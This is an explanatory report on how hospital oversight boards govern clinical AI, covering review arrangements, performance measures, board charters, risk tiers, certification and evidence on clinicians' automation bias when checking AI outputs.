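# Oversight boards for clinical AI: log audits, appeals and the limits of human approval

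## Clinical AI and the ways people oversee it

Clinical AI is software that uses a trained model to inform or make decisions about a patient's care. Hospitals use it to warn of infections, read mammograms, write up consultations and answer phone calls. They increasingly make an oversight board accountable for it. The board is a standing group of clinicians, data scientists, safety staff, lawyers and patients, with authority to approve, audit, restrict or stop the software. It cannot review everything the software produces, so it has to choose what people check, when they check it, and what power they have to change the result.

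### Four kinds of clinical AI

Risk prediction is among the most established uses of clinical AI. The Epic Sepsis Model, made by the health-records company Epic Systems, estimates a patient's chance of developing sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Every 15 minutes it scores each patient in the emergency department or in a hospital bed from 0 to 100, and staff get an alert when a score exceeds the hospital's threshold. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the current version on 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems and reported that 731 hospitals were using it by August 2025.

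Image-reading software looks for disease in scans and photographs. Under standard double reading, two radiologists read every mammogram. In MASAI, a Swedish trial of 105,934 women, AI sorted half the women's mammograms into those that needed one reader and those that needed two, and helped the radiologists find suspicious areas. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) reported the results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*.

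A third kind generates text. An AI scribe listens to a consultation and drafts the clinic note, which the physician edits and signs. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) describes 31 physicians at the University of California, Davis, who produced 7,545 notes this way in two months of 2024. The physicians graded 356 of the drafts and found that 18% left out something they would have included and 11.5% contained invented material. Nineteen drafts (5.3%) had an error that could have done serious harm if left uncorrected. One draft included an instruction for the patient to start aspirin for ankle pain, which was not the plan.

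AI agents carry out a task in several steps, looking up information and operating other software. Duke Cancer Institute is putting an AI voice agent on its nurse triage line at all eight of its North Carolina sites. Hughes (2026) reported in *Duke Cancer Institute to roll out AI agent to nurse triage line* that the share of calls going straight to a triage nurse fell by nearly two-thirds in the pilot. Amazon sells agents that handle patients' calls on their own, including prescription requests, according to Kayser (2026) in *Amazon is giving its patient-facing AI agents more to do*.

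A single system can combine these kinds of AI. For example, a telephone agent generates text as it talks, and it may also use a risk score when selecting whom to call back. Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, argue that evaluators should test the whole system, since a good model can still be part of a bad process.

### What happens when the model runs on one patient

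Developers train a model by adjusting its internal numbers until its results fit a large set of past cases. Running the finished model on a new patient is called inference. The FDA, the US regulator of drugs and medical devices, reproduces the official US definition of AI in its glossary. Under that definition, AI systems use inference to "formulate options for information or action".

One inference by the sepsis model works roughly as follows. At 2:15, the software collects the data it needs from the patient's record. The model turns the data into a score, say 31. The software compares the score with the hospital's threshold and either alerts someone or does nothing. The process repeats at 2:30. Each result is one output, as is a draft note or a renewed prescription.

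Information that never reaches the model cannot affect the score. Epic advises against relying on scores from the first hour of a visit if no blood count has come back yet. Wong and colleagues found that 30% of sepsis cases at the University of Michigan began before the patient had a score that was reliable by this standard. A text model's output can also change with the wording of the request and the surrounding material.

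### One prescription, three chances to check

In an invented case, a woman of 61 who takes lisinopril for high blood pressure asks her clinic to renew it. The clinic's AI agent for such requests looks up the drug, the dose, her last visit and her latest blood tests, then either renews the prescription or passes the request to a pharmacist. Three weeks ago another hospital found that her potassium was high, which lisinopril can make worse. That result is in her record as a scanned letter, which the agent cannot process.

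The clinic's first chance to catch the problem comes before it adopts the agent. It can run the software on live requests and store the results without letting them take effect. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* (Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues, 2026) calls this silent deployment. Staff then compare the agent's results with the pharmacists' decisions. If the test requests include a few patients with scanned letters, somebody may notice the gap, and the clinic can insist on a repair or keep such patients away from the agent. Either step would protect this woman and everyone like her. But if no such patient turns up during the test, the agent passes.

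The second chance comes after the agent prepares the renewal and before it takes effect. Under a rule of prior approval, a pharmacist must accept the renewal first. She may open the record, read the letter, stop the renewal and call the patient. Or she might see a tidy summary with normal blood results and click accept, perhaps because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other available information shows it is wrong.

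Without prior approval, the agent sends the renewal straight to the pharmacy. Five days later, a reviewer working through past cases finds the letter. By then the woman has taken five more tablets. The reviewer can get her in for a blood test that afternoon, and the clinic can search for other patients whose results arrived as scans, but neither step can undo the doses she has already taken.

### In the loop, on the loop, and afterwards

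People who write about AI oversight have names for these arrangements, and they do not all use them in the same way.

*Human in the loop* usually means prior approval, where a staff member reviews the output and decides whether and how to use it. With a *human on the loop*, the AI acts first. Staff supervise, take the cases that the software passes to them, and step in when something looks wrong. In the invented clinic, this could be a pharmacist who scans the morning's renewals at noon and cancels the bad ones before the pharmacy hands over the tablets. Poursoltan and colleagues separate this from a fully automated stage, in which the software works at scale and people mainly handle escalated cases and watch for safety problems. *Ethical–Regulatory Guidelines for AI in Palliative Care Rehabilitation* makes the same distinction between the two loops, based on whether a person can change the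 output before anyone acts on it.

In *AI and Human Oversight*, Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025) recommend a human in the loop for medium and high risks and a human on the loop for low ones. They add a third term, human in command, for people who hold final authority over the system and its objectives, a role close to that of an oversight board.

A *retrospective log audit* happens later still, after the outputs have taken effect. Auditors review logged cases, using the stored record of what the AI received, what it produced, which version ran and what people then did. In *appellate review*, someone who did not make the first decision decides a single contested case afresh and has the power to reverse that decision. Suppose the agent had refused the renewal because the woman's last visit was 13 months ago, and a pharmacist had upheld the refusal. She is nearly out of tablets, and she objects,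 so a physician with no part in the refusal looks at the case from the start. Appeals will mostly uncover wrongful refusals rather than wrongful approvals, since a patient who got the tablets she asked for has little reason to complain.

| Form of review | What it can prevent | What it can only discover |
|---|---|---|
| Human in the loop | Harm to this patient, if the reviewer notices the error | A fault in the tool, which will affect the next patient too until someone repairs it |
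| Human on the loop | Harm that takes hours or days to develop | Harm that follows at once, such as wrong advice to a caller |
| Retrospective log audit | The same error in later patients | Harm to the patients in the logged cases |
| Appellate review | Further harm from the contested decision | Harm from the wait before the reversal |

All four depend on two abilities, which Gaube, Langer and colleagues call monitoring and intervening in *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026). They give the example of software that looks for bleeding in head scans. A radiologist spots a false result and overrides it for one patient. A safety officer watches for patterns across many patients, and a committee then limits the software to certain groups. Gaube, Langer and colleagues consider the most serious failure to be a reviewer who can see the problem but has no authority to stop anything, because this gives the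 reviewer responsibility without control while still looking like oversight.

### How to tell whether the AI is any good

Reviewers need more than one percentage to describe how often the software is right. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients, 40 develop sepsis, and the software raises an alert for 24 of them. Its *sensitivity*, the share of true cases it catches, is 60%. It correctly raises no alert for 864 of the 960 patients without sepsis, so its *specificity*, the share of patients without the condition it correctly identifies, is 90%. It raises false alarms for the other 96, so staff receive 120 alerts, of which 24, or one in five, are correct.

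At a specificity of 90%, four alerts in five are still wrong because so few patients have the disease. The real figures are similar. Wong and colleagues set the threshold at each health system so that sensitivity was 60%. Specificity then ranged from 83% to 96%, and between 13% and 26% of the patients who triggered an alert developed sepsis. The score needed to reach that sensitivity was 14 at one system and 37 at another, so a hospital that copied its neighbour's threshold could miss many cases or raise many extra false alerts.

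Changing the threshold to produce more alerts raises sensitivity but lowers specificity, because the tool catches more cases and also raises more false alarms. A better tool improves one measure without worsening the other. In the Swedish trial, Gommers and colleagues found a sensitivity of 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it, while specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

*Calibration* is how closely the stated risks match what happens. If the software gives 100 patients a 20% risk each, about 20 of them should develop sepsis. If only ten do, the software overstates the risk twofold. Baydili and colleagues point out that a model can rank patients accurately by risk and still give poorly calibrated risks. Poor calibration matters when a rule such as "treat above 20%" depends on the stated risk.

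*Drift* is a change in the AI's performance over time caused by changes in patients, data, practice or the software. Suppose the invented hospital opens a cancer ward, where infections look different, and a year later the software catches 16 of 40 cases. Its sensitivity has fallen from 60% to 40%, though nobody has changed the model.

Drift is easy to misread once staff act on the alerts. Suppose the software flags 100 patients, of whom 20 would have developed sepsis, and early treatment prevents it in ten of them. The records then show ten cases instead of 20, so the model seems to have got worse even though its alerts helped. Poursoltan and colleagues give this as a reason to compare patients with and without the alerts, assigned at random if possible, before concluding that the model is at fault. Alerts can also make the model look more accurate than it is. An alert may prompt a doctor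 to order cultures and antibiotics, and Wong and colleagues used those orders as part of their definition of sepsis, so the alert could help create the case it predicted. They checked for this and found that sepsis rates had stayed in line with earlier years.

### Checking first is costly, checking later leaves patients exposed

A model that scores each patient every 15 minutes produces 96 scores per patient per day. In a hospital with 500 patients, that is 48,000 scores a day, too many for staff to approve one by one. Staff see only the alerts, so a patient whom the model wrongly scores as safe never comes up for review.

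Speed also makes human approval difficult. Poursoltan and colleagues point out that a clinician is not present in every conversation between a patient and a voice agent, so approving each sentence before the patient hears it may not be feasible. Call volume is also high, and an Amazon director quoted by Kayser said that up to 60% of patients' calls are routine. Kandikatla and Radeljić concede that waiting for a reviewer in an emergency can slow a decision that has to be quick.

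Where people do approve each output, it is hard to know how closely they look. The physicians at Davis made no changes to 14.9% of the 960 AI-drafted notes that had editing data. They may have been careless, but the drafts may equally have been good, since the physicians found nothing wrong with 68% of the notes they graded.

The operator of a mammography AI partly decides how much human checking remains, by setting the threshold that determines which images get a second reader and which get only one. The AI in the Swedish trial cut the work of reading mammograms by 44.2%, and *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review, stresses that such savings depend on that threshold.

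Utah already allows AI models to renew prescriptions, and renewals illustrate the trade-off between approving decisions beforehand and auditing them afterwards. Suppose the invented clinic receives 200 requests each working day and the agent gets 1% of them wrong. If a pharmacist spends two minutes approving each one, the work takes nearly seven hours a day, and every patient waits, including the 198 whose renewals were fine. If the clinic instead audits the log on Fridays, ten patients a week receive a wrong renewal, and Monday's patients have had theirs for four days by the time of the audit. Auditing every case takes as many hours as prior approval. Auditing a random twentieth takes about 100 minutes a week and finds, on average, one wrong renewal every two weeks. The hours spent on review don't alone determine whether people who check only afterwards have meaningful human control, which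 also requires that the system respond to human reasons and that an identifiable person answer for it.

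## Setting up the board: members, powers and scope

A hospital makes an oversight board answerable for its clinical AI by writing a charter. The charter states which software the board covers, who sits on the board, and whether it can refuse a tool that the chief executive wants.

US hospitals have something close to a common starting point in Joint Commission and CHAI's *Guidance on The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare*, published in September 2025. Joint Commission is the country's largest healthcare accreditor. CHAI, the Coalition for Health AI, is an association of health systems, technology companies, academics and patient groups. The two bodies ask each organisation for a formal structure to oversee its AI, a lead with technical expertise, and regular reports to the governing board, which is legally responsible for the organisation. They leave most of the design to the hospital.

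### A new board or an existing committee

A hospital may not need a new body. Joint Commission and CHAI say the oversight group need not be a standalone team, and they advise hospitals to use their existing quality, safety and compliance structures where they can. Divakaran (2026) argues more strongly for this in *Clinically Aligned AI Governance*. Hospitals already collect incident reports and investigate the causes of harm. If they run AI governance separately, the people who do that work may never see the software's part in an injury. *AI Governance in Health Information Practice* makes a similar case for building on the existing compliance programme.

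Rob Allen, chief executive of the 33-hospital system Intermountain Health, wrote responsibility for AI into the charter of every existing committee of its governing board, according to *Avoiding Missteps* (2026), the American Hospital Association's account of a panel of executives. Teams drawn from several departments approve or reject uses of AI within their own area, and they aim to decide within 30 days of the first idea.

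The best argument for a new body is the experience of UW Health in Wisconsin, which first tried to manage without one. *Governance of Clinical AI applications to facilitate safe and equitable deployment* (Liao, Adelaine and colleagues, 2022) describes how the health system began with a separate workgroup for each model. The workgroups were nimble and knew their subject, but nobody had an overview of all the models, and nothing kept standards consistent. UW Health therefore set up a Clinical AI and Predictive Analytics Committee above them. The committee received every proposal and commissioned a sub-committee for each application, which continued to monitor the tool after launch.

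By August 2022 this arrangement had overseen ten deployments, two retirements and one tool that never went live, across nine applications. One of the retired models predicted crowded days in an emergency department so that managers could call in an extra doctor. The hospital no longer needed the predictions after a large rise in patient numbers led it to increase its daily staffing.

Nine applications is a small number by current standards. CommonSpirit Health, with 150 hospitals, now tracks 260 active AI tools. If it gave each one a sub-committee of six, it would have 1,560 seats to fill. Starting with an existing committee takes fewer people, but someone still has to keep the full list and decide which tools deserve close review.

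### Advice or a veto

CommonSpirit's committee has 25 members and can veto proposed uses of AI. AHA reports that the committee has rejected 17. It also dropped an AI scribe vendor while renegotiating the contract, because the vendor could not meet its terms on patient data. AHA does not explain why the 17 were rejected, so it is hard to tell whether the committee is strict or just sees a lot of bad proposals.

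The committee at UC Davis Health has the narrower job of deciding whether a tool is "safe enough" to use there. Its criteria, listed in UC Davis Health's *Analytics Oversight Committee (AOC)*, are safety, accuracy, fairness and evidence. A tool that passes may still need other reviews, including procurement, legal, privacy and IT. If the committee rejects a tool, the people who proposed it get written reasons and can take the request to the parent committee.

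That appeal is open to people who want a tool put into use. UC Davis Health's public page lists no similar appeal for a nurse who thinks an approved tool is dangerous, and no power to suspend the tool. Changes to the model, the workflow or the patient group may trigger a new review, but only staff can read the detailed rules for this.

A committee at North Country Hospital, a small hospital in Newport, Vermont, can recommend approval, conditional approval or deferral, but not outright refusal. Batchelder and Dale describe the process in useful detail in *AI Governance Is No Longer Optional*. However, Dale co-chairs the committee and Batchelder's consultancy sponsored the article, so their praise for the results should carry less weight.

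Executives have a fair case for keeping a board advisory in decisions about whether to adopt a tool. They control the budget and answer for the contract, and a three-month delay usually does limited damage. The case is much weaker once the tool is in use. If the board finds that the tool is hurting patients and can only give advice, it has the responsibility without control that Gaube, Langer and colleagues warned about.

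### Members, and the people who want the tool

*Advancing healthcare AI governance through a comprehensive maturity model* (Hussein, Zink and colleagues, 2026) reviews published frameworks for AI in healthcare, which generally recommend a committee of data scientists, AI developers, clinicians, ethical and legal experts, and patient representatives. The Joint Commission and CHAI add executives and people who know cybersecurity, privacy and incident reporting, but only as members the team "could include".

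The mix matters because members notice different things. At North Country, a clinician may ask whether the tool affects clinical judgment, IT asks where the data goes, and compliance asks whether patients need to know. Batchelder and Dale found it helpful that some members had hardly used AI. The enthusiasts knew what the software could do, and the newcomers asked how it would work day to day and what could go wrong.

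*Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery*, a surgical society's white paper, recommends putting patients on the committee. So does the National Academy of Medicine's code of conduct for AI, according to *Bridging the governance gap in health artificial intelligence*. But accounts of two existing committees don't mention patients. AHA describes CommonSpirit's committee as covering technology, clinical care, ethics, mission and finance, and Batchelder and Dale list only professional roles at North Country.

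One patient among 25 professionals may have little influence, especially if the meeting papers are full of calibration curves. A hospital could instead take particular questions to its patient and family advisory council, if it has one. That would work for the wording of a consent notice, but less well for deciding which errors are tolerable, because the council would hear about the tool after the committee had framed the choice. For tools that deal with patients directly, it seems better to give a patient a seat on the committee, with some training and preferably a second patient member.

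Conflicts of interest are harder to fix by adding members, because the clinician who knows a tool best is often the one who asked for it. To address this, Divakaran adapts the "three lines" model of organisational oversight. Executives and clinical leaders form the first line and decide what the AI is for and when staff may use it. Risk, safety and quality staff turn those decisions into safeguards. Internal auditors and outside regulators check whether the first two groups did their work.

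At the invented clinic with the prescription-renewal agent, the medical director would be responsible for the decision to use it, a medication-safety pharmacist would set its limits and monitor the results, and an auditor who reports to neither of them would test whether the limits hold. Divakaran derived this oversight model from regulations, standards and published cases, and did not test it in a hospital. It also depends on having enough people to fill three separate roles.

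Real committees do not always separate these roles. The UC Davis committee oversees a data-science group that both helps develop models and evaluates their performance. Other offices at UC Davis Health consider whether a tool could make money. None of this is improper, but a member who built a tool, or whose department stands to profit from it, should explain the tool to the board and then leave the room for the vote.

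### One owner for each tool, and a list of all the tools

A board of 25 cannot manage a tool from day to day. *Operationalizing AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Biomarkers* recommends a named clinical owner for each tool, as well as an oversight body. UC Davis Health requires every submission to have a committed clinical or business champion and an executive sponsor. At North Country, the owner must report results to the committee. A clinician will understand the tool's errors, but a manager can more easily find the money and staff to correct them. For a tool that affects treatment, a clinician is the safer choice of owner if a manager has agreed to help.

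According to the biomarkers paper, the oversight body should approve the tool's intended use, the patients it covers, its prohibited uses and the data it depends on before launch. It should also decide how staff will monitor the tool, report incidents and handle updates. In the invented clinic, the data requirement would have made somebody record that the agent cannot read scanned letters, and the woman with high potassium might never have received her renewal.

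The board also needs an inventory. Ken Grubbs of Joint Commission told Healthcare Dive that organisations need some type of registry of the products they use and a way to track changes to them. His colleague William Walders recalled a hospital asking whether the AI in its laundry machines had to go through governance. Walders thought it did not, because a washing machine does not provide clinical decisions.

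Other cases are less obvious. UW Health's committee covered models that predict how long patients will stay, since these affect access to care, but not models that predict whether a bill will be paid. Guidance from the Joint Commission and CHAI does include billing and insurance authorisation. UW Health also did not necessarily review AI inside an FDA-approved device if the hospital could not modify it and its performance was well known. Skipping these reviews saves work, but such devices should at least be on the list, because the hospital's patients may differ from those in the original tests and the hospital can stop using a tool even if it cannot modify it.

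The hardest AI tools to list are those that come inside products bought for other purposes. Liao and colleagues acknowledged in 2022 that their committee might not know about algorithms inside broader products, and the problem has since become routine. North Country will move to Epic's records system in spring 2027 and expects the system to have many more AI features by then. A hospital that checks for AI only when it signs a contract will miss features added in later upgrades.

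### Risk tiers

Risk tiers let the board spend its time on the tools that could do the most harm. CHAI's *AI Governance in Community Health* (2026), a set of slides for health centres in New York, lists 11 factors that affect the risk to patients. Staff rate the tool as low, medium or high on each. Three of the factors work like this:

| Factor | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the patient | Back-office work | Indirect effect, such as scheduling | Informs a clinician's judgment, or deals with the patient directly |
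| Human in the loop | An expert always reviews the output before anyone acts | Review is optional | Nobody reviews the output first |
| Data transparency | The hospital has full access to the training data | Partial access | No access |

The hypothetical clinic's agent renews prescriptions without prior approval, so it rates high on the first two factors. It also rates high on the third if its vendor keeps the training data secret. If the clinic requires a pharmacist to approve each renewal, the agent's rating on the second factor drops from high to low, even though it makes the same mistakes as before. A review earns full credit on the scale even if the reviewer is tired or hurried.

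A physician signs every note drafted by the AI scribe at UC Davis, so the scribe rates low on this factor. Joint Commission and CHAI also put documentation tools in the group that needs only periodic checks. Yet some of the scribe's drafts contained errors that could have caused serious harm. Other factors may raise the scribe's rating, but a board should not base the rating on the signature alone.

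CHAI (2026) released the third version of its rating tool in September and calls it a starting point for deciding where fuller assessment is needed. CHAI expects each organisation to apply its own tolerance for risk, so the board must choose how to combine the ratings. Averaging them would let ten low-risk ratings mask a high-risk one. Using the worst rating would be more cautious, at least for factors such as the consequences of failure.

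Tiers also speed up the review of simple cases. North Country has a fast track for administrative tools that play no part in diagnosis or other decisions about a patient's care. Without a fast track, a committee can use up its meeting time on tools such as appointment reminders.

### Meetings, and who can stop a tool between them

Intermountain's 30-day target suits a health system that wants quick answers. UC Davis Health sets no standard time because its models differ so much in complexity. For tools already in use, North Country re-evaluates each one every year and after major upgrades, while UW Health's sub-committees met as often as their application required. A board will probably need both a fixed date for each review and a list of events that trigger an earlier one, so that tools with no such events still get reviewed.

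A tool can start giving dangerous advice between board meetings, so the charter should specify who can suspend it. Hussein and colleagues found that the frameworks recommend some means of aborting a tool after major errors. If only the full board can do this, patients remain at risk until it has a quorum, but if anybody on the ward can, one false alarm could switch off sepsis warnings for the whole hospital, which is also dangerous. A workable compromise is to give the power to one named person on call, with a deputy, and require the board to confirm or reverse the decision within a few days.

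The power to switch off a tool also has to work in practice. Someone must know how to do it, the contract must allow the hospital to do it, and staff need another way to do their work while the tool is off.

### From guidance to a certificate

Governance is the first of seven elements in the 2025 guidance. The others are privacy and transparency, data security, quality monitoring, confidential reporting of safety events, assessment of risk and bias, and training. Joint Commission and CHAI want hospitals to share reports of AI-related harm anonymously through an independent organisation so that others can learn from them.

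CHAI (2026) followed in May with basic, practical playbooks in eight areas, developed with help from more than 150 people in the field. Under the playbook on organisational structure, a health centre should appoint a lead, form a committee from several departments, create an intake process, and define who can escalate or override a decision. Other playbooks cover budgets, incident reports, vendor contracts and the criteria for retiring a tool.

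Joint Commission then launched a voluntary AI certification in June 2026. Its standards cover governance, data management, risk and bias, monitoring, and transparency and training. Any healthcare organisation may apply, even one without Joint Commission accreditation, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Joint Commission launches voluntary AI certification program for healthcare organizations*.

Joint Commission certifies organisations under the programme, not individual AI products, so a certified hospital could still be running a poor sepsis model. The certificate is evidence that the hospital has a process that should find the problem. Hackensack Meridian Health (2026), a network in New Jersey, announced in July that it was the first to earn the certificate. Its statement lists the areas that Joint Commission examined, but gives no error rates for any tool and does not describe any tool that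 the network refused or withdrew. A patient who reads "certified" on the hospital's website could easily overestimate what the certificate covers.

URAC, another accrediting organisation, has its own programme. Gaikwad (2026), in *Under the Microscope*, calls it healthcare's first AI accreditation.

The guidance and the certificate are both voluntary. *Making shiny objects illuminating* notes this about CHAI's recommendations and warns that they may ask for more than is practical. However, a law firm's analysis, National Law Review's *Joint Commission and Coalition for Health AI Release First-of-Its-Kind Guidance* (2025), expects the guidance to influence future accreditation surveys, which could make it much harder for hospitals to ignore.

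CHAI has its own conflict of interest. CHAI (2025) counts technology companies and start-ups among its nearly 3,000 members, and the group that developed its risk tool included technology vendors as well as hospitals. Including vendors makes sense because they know how their software fails, but they also have a reason to prefer light rules. A hospital can use CHAI's templates and still set stricter terms for its own suppliers.

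### Vendors and small hospitals

The Institute for Healthcare Improvement's *AI Governance* describes a "flipped responsibility", in which the health system is accountable for validating AI that a vendor built. Joint Commission and CHAI advise hospitals to ask how the vendor tested the tool, whether the vendor will test it on local patients, and who will monitor it after launch. They allow the vendor to supply the monitoring dashboard. This is convenient, but it means the vendor is evaluating its own product, so the board should be able to check some of the results against patients' records.

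Contracts need care because the audit right that the Joint Commission and CHAI suggest lets a hospital check whether the vendor follows the agreement on using patient data, but does not clearly cover how well the model performs. CHAI's playbooks also cover ongoing performance reviews, audit rights and exit clauses. The biomarkers paper adds that a hospital should keep its own record of which model version is running, whatever the vendor provides.

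A system with 150 hospitals can reject a vendor, but CHAI acknowledges that community health centres have little negotiating power and often have small compliance teams and limited IT. AHA's *Closing the Digital Divide* (2026) adds that many rural hospitals lack the patient volume and expertise to adapt or maintain AI models.

Good management cannot solve the problem of low case volume. Suppose a small hospital sees ten cases of sepsis a year and uses a tool that catches 60% of cases on average. By chance alone, the tool will catch four or fewer in about one year out of six. The board could not tell such a year from a real decline in performance. It would need to pool results with other hospitals, and CHAI suggests that small centres explore shared services with their peers.

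The Joint Commission considered prescribing who should sit on the committee but decided not to. Walders told Healthcare Dive that a small hospital's chief operating officer may also fix the boiler. This flexibility makes certification possible for small hospitals, but it also means that two certified organisations can have very different boards. Hussein and colleagues instead propose a scale with five levels of governance, so that a hospital can choose a target that fits its resources. North Country has no data-science department or chief AI officer, and manages with a committee, a request form and a named owner for each tool.

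### Why a research ethics committee cannot do this job

Hospitals that do research already have a committee that protects participants by deciding whether a proposed study treats them acceptably. In the United States this is the institutional review board (IRB). An AI oversight board decides whether the hospital should use a tool in ordinary care, and it remains responsible for the tool as long as it is running.

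A hospital can need both decisions for one project. In *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records*, an ethics committee classed the project as a practice study, so it could go live without a formal trial protocol. The hospital's medical leadership then separately authorised clinicians to use the tool.

UW Health divided the work in the same way. Its AI committee oversaw tools meant to improve care, the IRB and research leaders oversaw tools used for research, and the two sides cooperated so that no application was missed. UC Davis Health also keeps its IRB separate, but its AI committee reviews models for clinical research too, and asks for an IRB-approved protocol when one is needed.

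Some projects will be hard to classify as either routine evaluation or research. If a hospital randomly withholds sepsis alerts for some patients to find out whether the alerts help, it is checking a tool it already uses, but it may also be experimenting on those patients. The oversight board should take that plan to the IRB before the hospital withholds any alerts.

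## How well clinicians catch AI errors before they take effect

Prior approval protects patients only if the approver notices the AI's errors. In experiments, clinicians have missed many of them.

### Faulty drafts and faulty advice

Biro and colleagues (2025), summarised in PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, simulated something close to everyday prior approval. Twenty primary care physicians from one hospital system in the Baltimore–Washington area read 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply that they could edit before "sending". Four of the drafts contained errors. On average, the physicians let two-thirds of the faulty drafts through, and only one physician corrected all four. Each faulty draft got past at least 13 of the 20 physicians. Even so, 90% of the physicians called the drafts trustworthy and 75% called them safe to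 use.

If the pharmacist at the invented clinic missed errors at the same rate, and the agent got ten renewals wrong in a week, she would stop about three and about seven patients would get the wrong renewal. Checking a renewal is a different job from reading a message, so her actual rate could be much better or much worse.

Human checking can also be effective. *For the record*, a review of AI note-taking tools, reports that human editing cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. But those notes were poor to begin with, and a garbled drug name is probably easier to spot than a fluent but false sentence.

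Other experiments test advice instead of drafts. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 physicians had taken a 20-hour course on large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, that covered how to evaluate their output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half the physicians, the researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations. Assessors who did not know the group assignments scored diagnostic reasoning at 84.9% for physicians given sound advice and 73.3% for those given the faulty set. The first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the sound-advice group and 76.1% in the other.

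These averages understate the effect of a wrong recommendation, because half the cases in the faulty set had no planted error. If both groups did equally well on cases without a planted error, the physicians given the faulty set named the right diagnosis in about 62% of the cases with one. That is a large drop, although they were still right in most of these cases.

Wrong AI suggestions also mislead specialists. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) recounts a 2023 experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on the standard scale of suspicion. The radiologists saw a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced radiologists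 and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* also reports that trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong AI outputs more often.

Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same incorrect advice lowered physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether it was labeled as coming from an AI or from a human expert.

*Black Box Warning* cites evidence from outside the laboratory, in a study of heart tracings that software had wrongly labelled as atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat). Clinicians accepted the wrong label in a quarter of cases, and 10% of cases led to unnecessary drugs for heart rhythm or blood clotting. The miss rate of a quarter is far lower than the two-thirds in the message study, so a board cannot apply one tool's figure to every tool.

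### Why competent reviewers miss errors

In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) measured anchoring, the pull of the first answer a person sees, in 228 US critical care physicians. The physicians read up to six difficult sepsis cases and chose doses of fluid and of drugs that raise blood pressure. They picked the exact plan the software favoured in 8.0% of decisions without AI, and in 26.8% when they saw it as a recommendation. The rise was not significantly smaller when the plan was poor.

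Rare errors are hard to catch because approval is nearly always the right response. At the invented clinic, a pharmacist who checks 100 renewals carefully will find that 99 of the checks changed nothing. Errors were much more common in the experiments, where the AI was wrong on 12 of the 40 test mammograms, four of the 18 messages and three of the six Pakistani cases. These higher error rates don't necessarily make the results a worst case, because people who keep running into errors have good reason to become suspicious, and the pharmacist has very little.

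Time pressure makes a proper check less likely. *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* lists heavy workload, complex tasks and short deadlines as conditions that increase automation bias. *For the record* gives a mean editing time of 4.5 minutes per AI-drafted note in simulations. At that pace, a physician with 20 patients a day would need an hour and a half for editing, and few clinics set aside that much time. People also defer more when an output is harder to verify, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*. This is a problem because the outputs that most need a second opinion often take the longest to check.

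Missing information is a different problem because the reviewer has to notice something that is not on the screen. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 sets of mammograms with and without AI prompts. For cancers the AI had failed to mark, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% without the AI and 39% with it, apparently because the unmarked images reassured them.

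Sometimes a reviewer could not find the error even with unlimited time. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* tested two AI scribes on simulated consultations that included 20 mistakes by an interpreter. One scribe carried 11 of the mistakes into the clinic notes and the other carried 12. Ten of the 20 mistakes distorted the patient's own words, and one scribe carried over eight of these while the other carried over all ten. A physician who does not speak the patient's language relies on the same wrong translation as the scribe, so the note will look accurate to her.

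Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies May Increase Primary Care Clinician Editing* (2026) covers a Dartmouth-led analysis of more than 146,000 conversations between patients and primary care clinics. The analysis found that AI-drafted replies, too, often missed clinical context. A physician who knows the patient may supply that context from memory, but a colleague covering the inbox for a week probably won't.

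Alert fatigue leads staff to make the opposite mistake, dismissing a correct warning because so many earlier ones were wrong. Sánchez cites an outside test of the Epic Sepsis Model across 38,455 hospital stays, in which only about 12% of alerts were correct. A nurse who ignored every alert would have been right about 88% of the time, but would have missed every real case the model flagged. Telling staff to be more sceptical of AI could therefore help when they review drafted messages but do harm when they respond to sepsis alerts.

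### Does using AI erode the skill needed to check it?

Clinicians who rely on AI for months may get worse at doing the same work themselves, which would leave them less able to spot the AI's errors. The main evidence comes from four endoscopy centres in Poland. In late 2021 the centres introduced software that marks possible polyps on the screen during a colonoscopy, a camera examination of the large bowel. They used it on some days and not on others.

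*Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) reports the results of Budzyń and colleagues (2025), who studied only colonoscopies done without AI software. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In the three months before the software was introduced, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the three months afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4% of 648 examinations.

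Zhou is cautious about blaming the AI. The patients were not the same in the two periods, and the paper does not fully explain why the later patients were examined without AI. It also does not report how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which could easily affect how much they found. The average number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed, at 0.062 before and 0.063 after. However, the later group included more men, who tend to have more adenomas, so that difference should have raised the rate.

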